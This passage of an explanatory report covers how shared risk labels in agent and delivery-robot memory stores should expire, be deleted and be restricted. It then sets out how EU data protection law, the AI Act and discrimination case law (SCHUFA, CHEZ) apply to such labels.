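
Access rules have to cover every way of reading an entry. When Margalit and colleagues first tested MemClaw, an agent that requested an entry by its identification number only had to belong to the right customer organisation. The system did not apply the narrower limits on which agents and fleets could read the entry. The operator fixed this during the study. Similarly, a withdrawn label might no longer appear in a fleet's searches, but agents could still read it another way.

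**A label's expiry date** should depend on how strong the original evidence was and how long such dangers last. If a danger has a 10% chance of ending each month, a label that was 95% likely to be right when written falls below 50% after about six months. A label that started at 60% does so in less than two. These figures are calculated, not experimental. Experiments do suggest that the store should enforce the date itself, since showing agents a memory's age didn't make them check the memory. When a label expires, B should become "unknown" and receive a few test visits. Marking it "safe" could send the whole fleet into a danger that still exists.

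False warnings persist because agents avoid what they were warned about, so a company with time for only a few checks should reserve most of them for labels that restrict what the fleet does. Nakayashiki's experiment with outdated warnings supports this, but it doesn't show how to choose which of hundreds of warnings to check.

**Deletion.** Deleting a label is easier when robots keep fewer copies of it. Robots could look up a label whenever they need it, but this fails when they lose their connection. Alternatively, each copy could expire after a week unless the store renews it, so a copy that misses the deletion message would last at most seven days. Summaries are harder to correct, because a line such as "restaurants in B are unreliable" may remain after the theft report behind it is deleted. Ding and colleagues list five properties that an agent's stored state should always preserve,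 one of which is that deletions spread to derived records. They also drafted a test that scores how a memory system changes and repairs its records instead of how well it answers questions. In a pilot, they found that current memory software does not expose some of the information such a test needs.

**Forbidden labels.** A company could refuse to store verdicts on ethnic groups or whole neighbourhoods, or any verdict on a person entered without a reason. It could still record that someone robbed a robot at a particular corner. Chen found that most models let an individual's record override a group label, which gives this approach some support. A ban on group labels alone is easy to evade by accident, since place labels can have the same effect. Too broad a ban could remove a life-saving warning, so it should cover verdicts but not the observations behind them.

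### Correction and automated decisions under EU data protection law

Some of these rules have legal counterparts. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. An organisation that corrects or erases an entry must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A separate directive gives people similar but more limited rights over police records.

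The GDPR covers only personal data. "Refuse orders from this customer" qualifies, but "District B: high theft risk" describes a place, so residents gain rights over that label only when software attaches it to their accounts. Even so, the right to correction helps only if the label is wrong. If it is accurate, residents can object to its use, and a company that relies on its own legitimate interests must then show compelling grounds to continue.

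Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human review and contest the decision. Automatically refusing someone a loan would normally count as significant. Refusing to deliver one dinner probably would not, though losing all deliveries could matter a great deal to someone who can't leave home.

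In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and banks used its scores to make lending decisions. The court held that the calculation is itself an automated decision if the banks draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the operator of a shared store might be responsible for a customer's risk score even when another company refuses the order.

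The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to Article 22. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the change to that article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing rights remain in force until the institutions adopt a change.

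### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. This kind of loop closely matches the process in the urn model. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so a developer could use weighting, exploration or something else.

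Article 15 does not yet apply to any high-risk system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these systems, partly because technical standards were late. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) noted that only one of the harmonised standards for these systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

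| Rule | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on some predictions of individual crime (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 15, for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the listed uses. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore run an older learning system for more than three years before Article 15 applied to it.

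Article 15 may not apply to delivery robots. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which probably includes these robots, to a group of products that the article does not directly cover. The Commission can add similar requirements to machinery law instead. Software that only makes a service more efficient does not count as a safety component, so an ordinary route planner may not be high-risk anyway.

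Article 5 forbids AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban applies even if the predictions are accurate, so it is a legal version of a forbidden label. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" also leaves room for tools that combine a profile with other evidence. PredPol's maps would probably have been outside the ban because they ranked places and made no predictions about particular people.

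A company that wants to know whether its label on B works as an ethnic label may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally restricts. Article 4a now allows developers and users of many kinds of AI system to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The company must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article doesn't require companies to check for bias, and its ban on passing the data on would make it difficult for several companies to audit a shared store together.

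### Discrimination law and labels on whole districts

These provisions do little to help an honest customer whose district has an accurate label. EU law against racial discrimination may help more. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered the case of CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, citing widespread tampering. In other districts the meters were less than two metres up, where customers could read them.

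The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma, but the court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the practice was justified, which would depend partly on whether CHEZ could have prevented tampering by less harmful means. A delivery company that refused every order from a district like B could face the same question, even if its figures on theft were correct.
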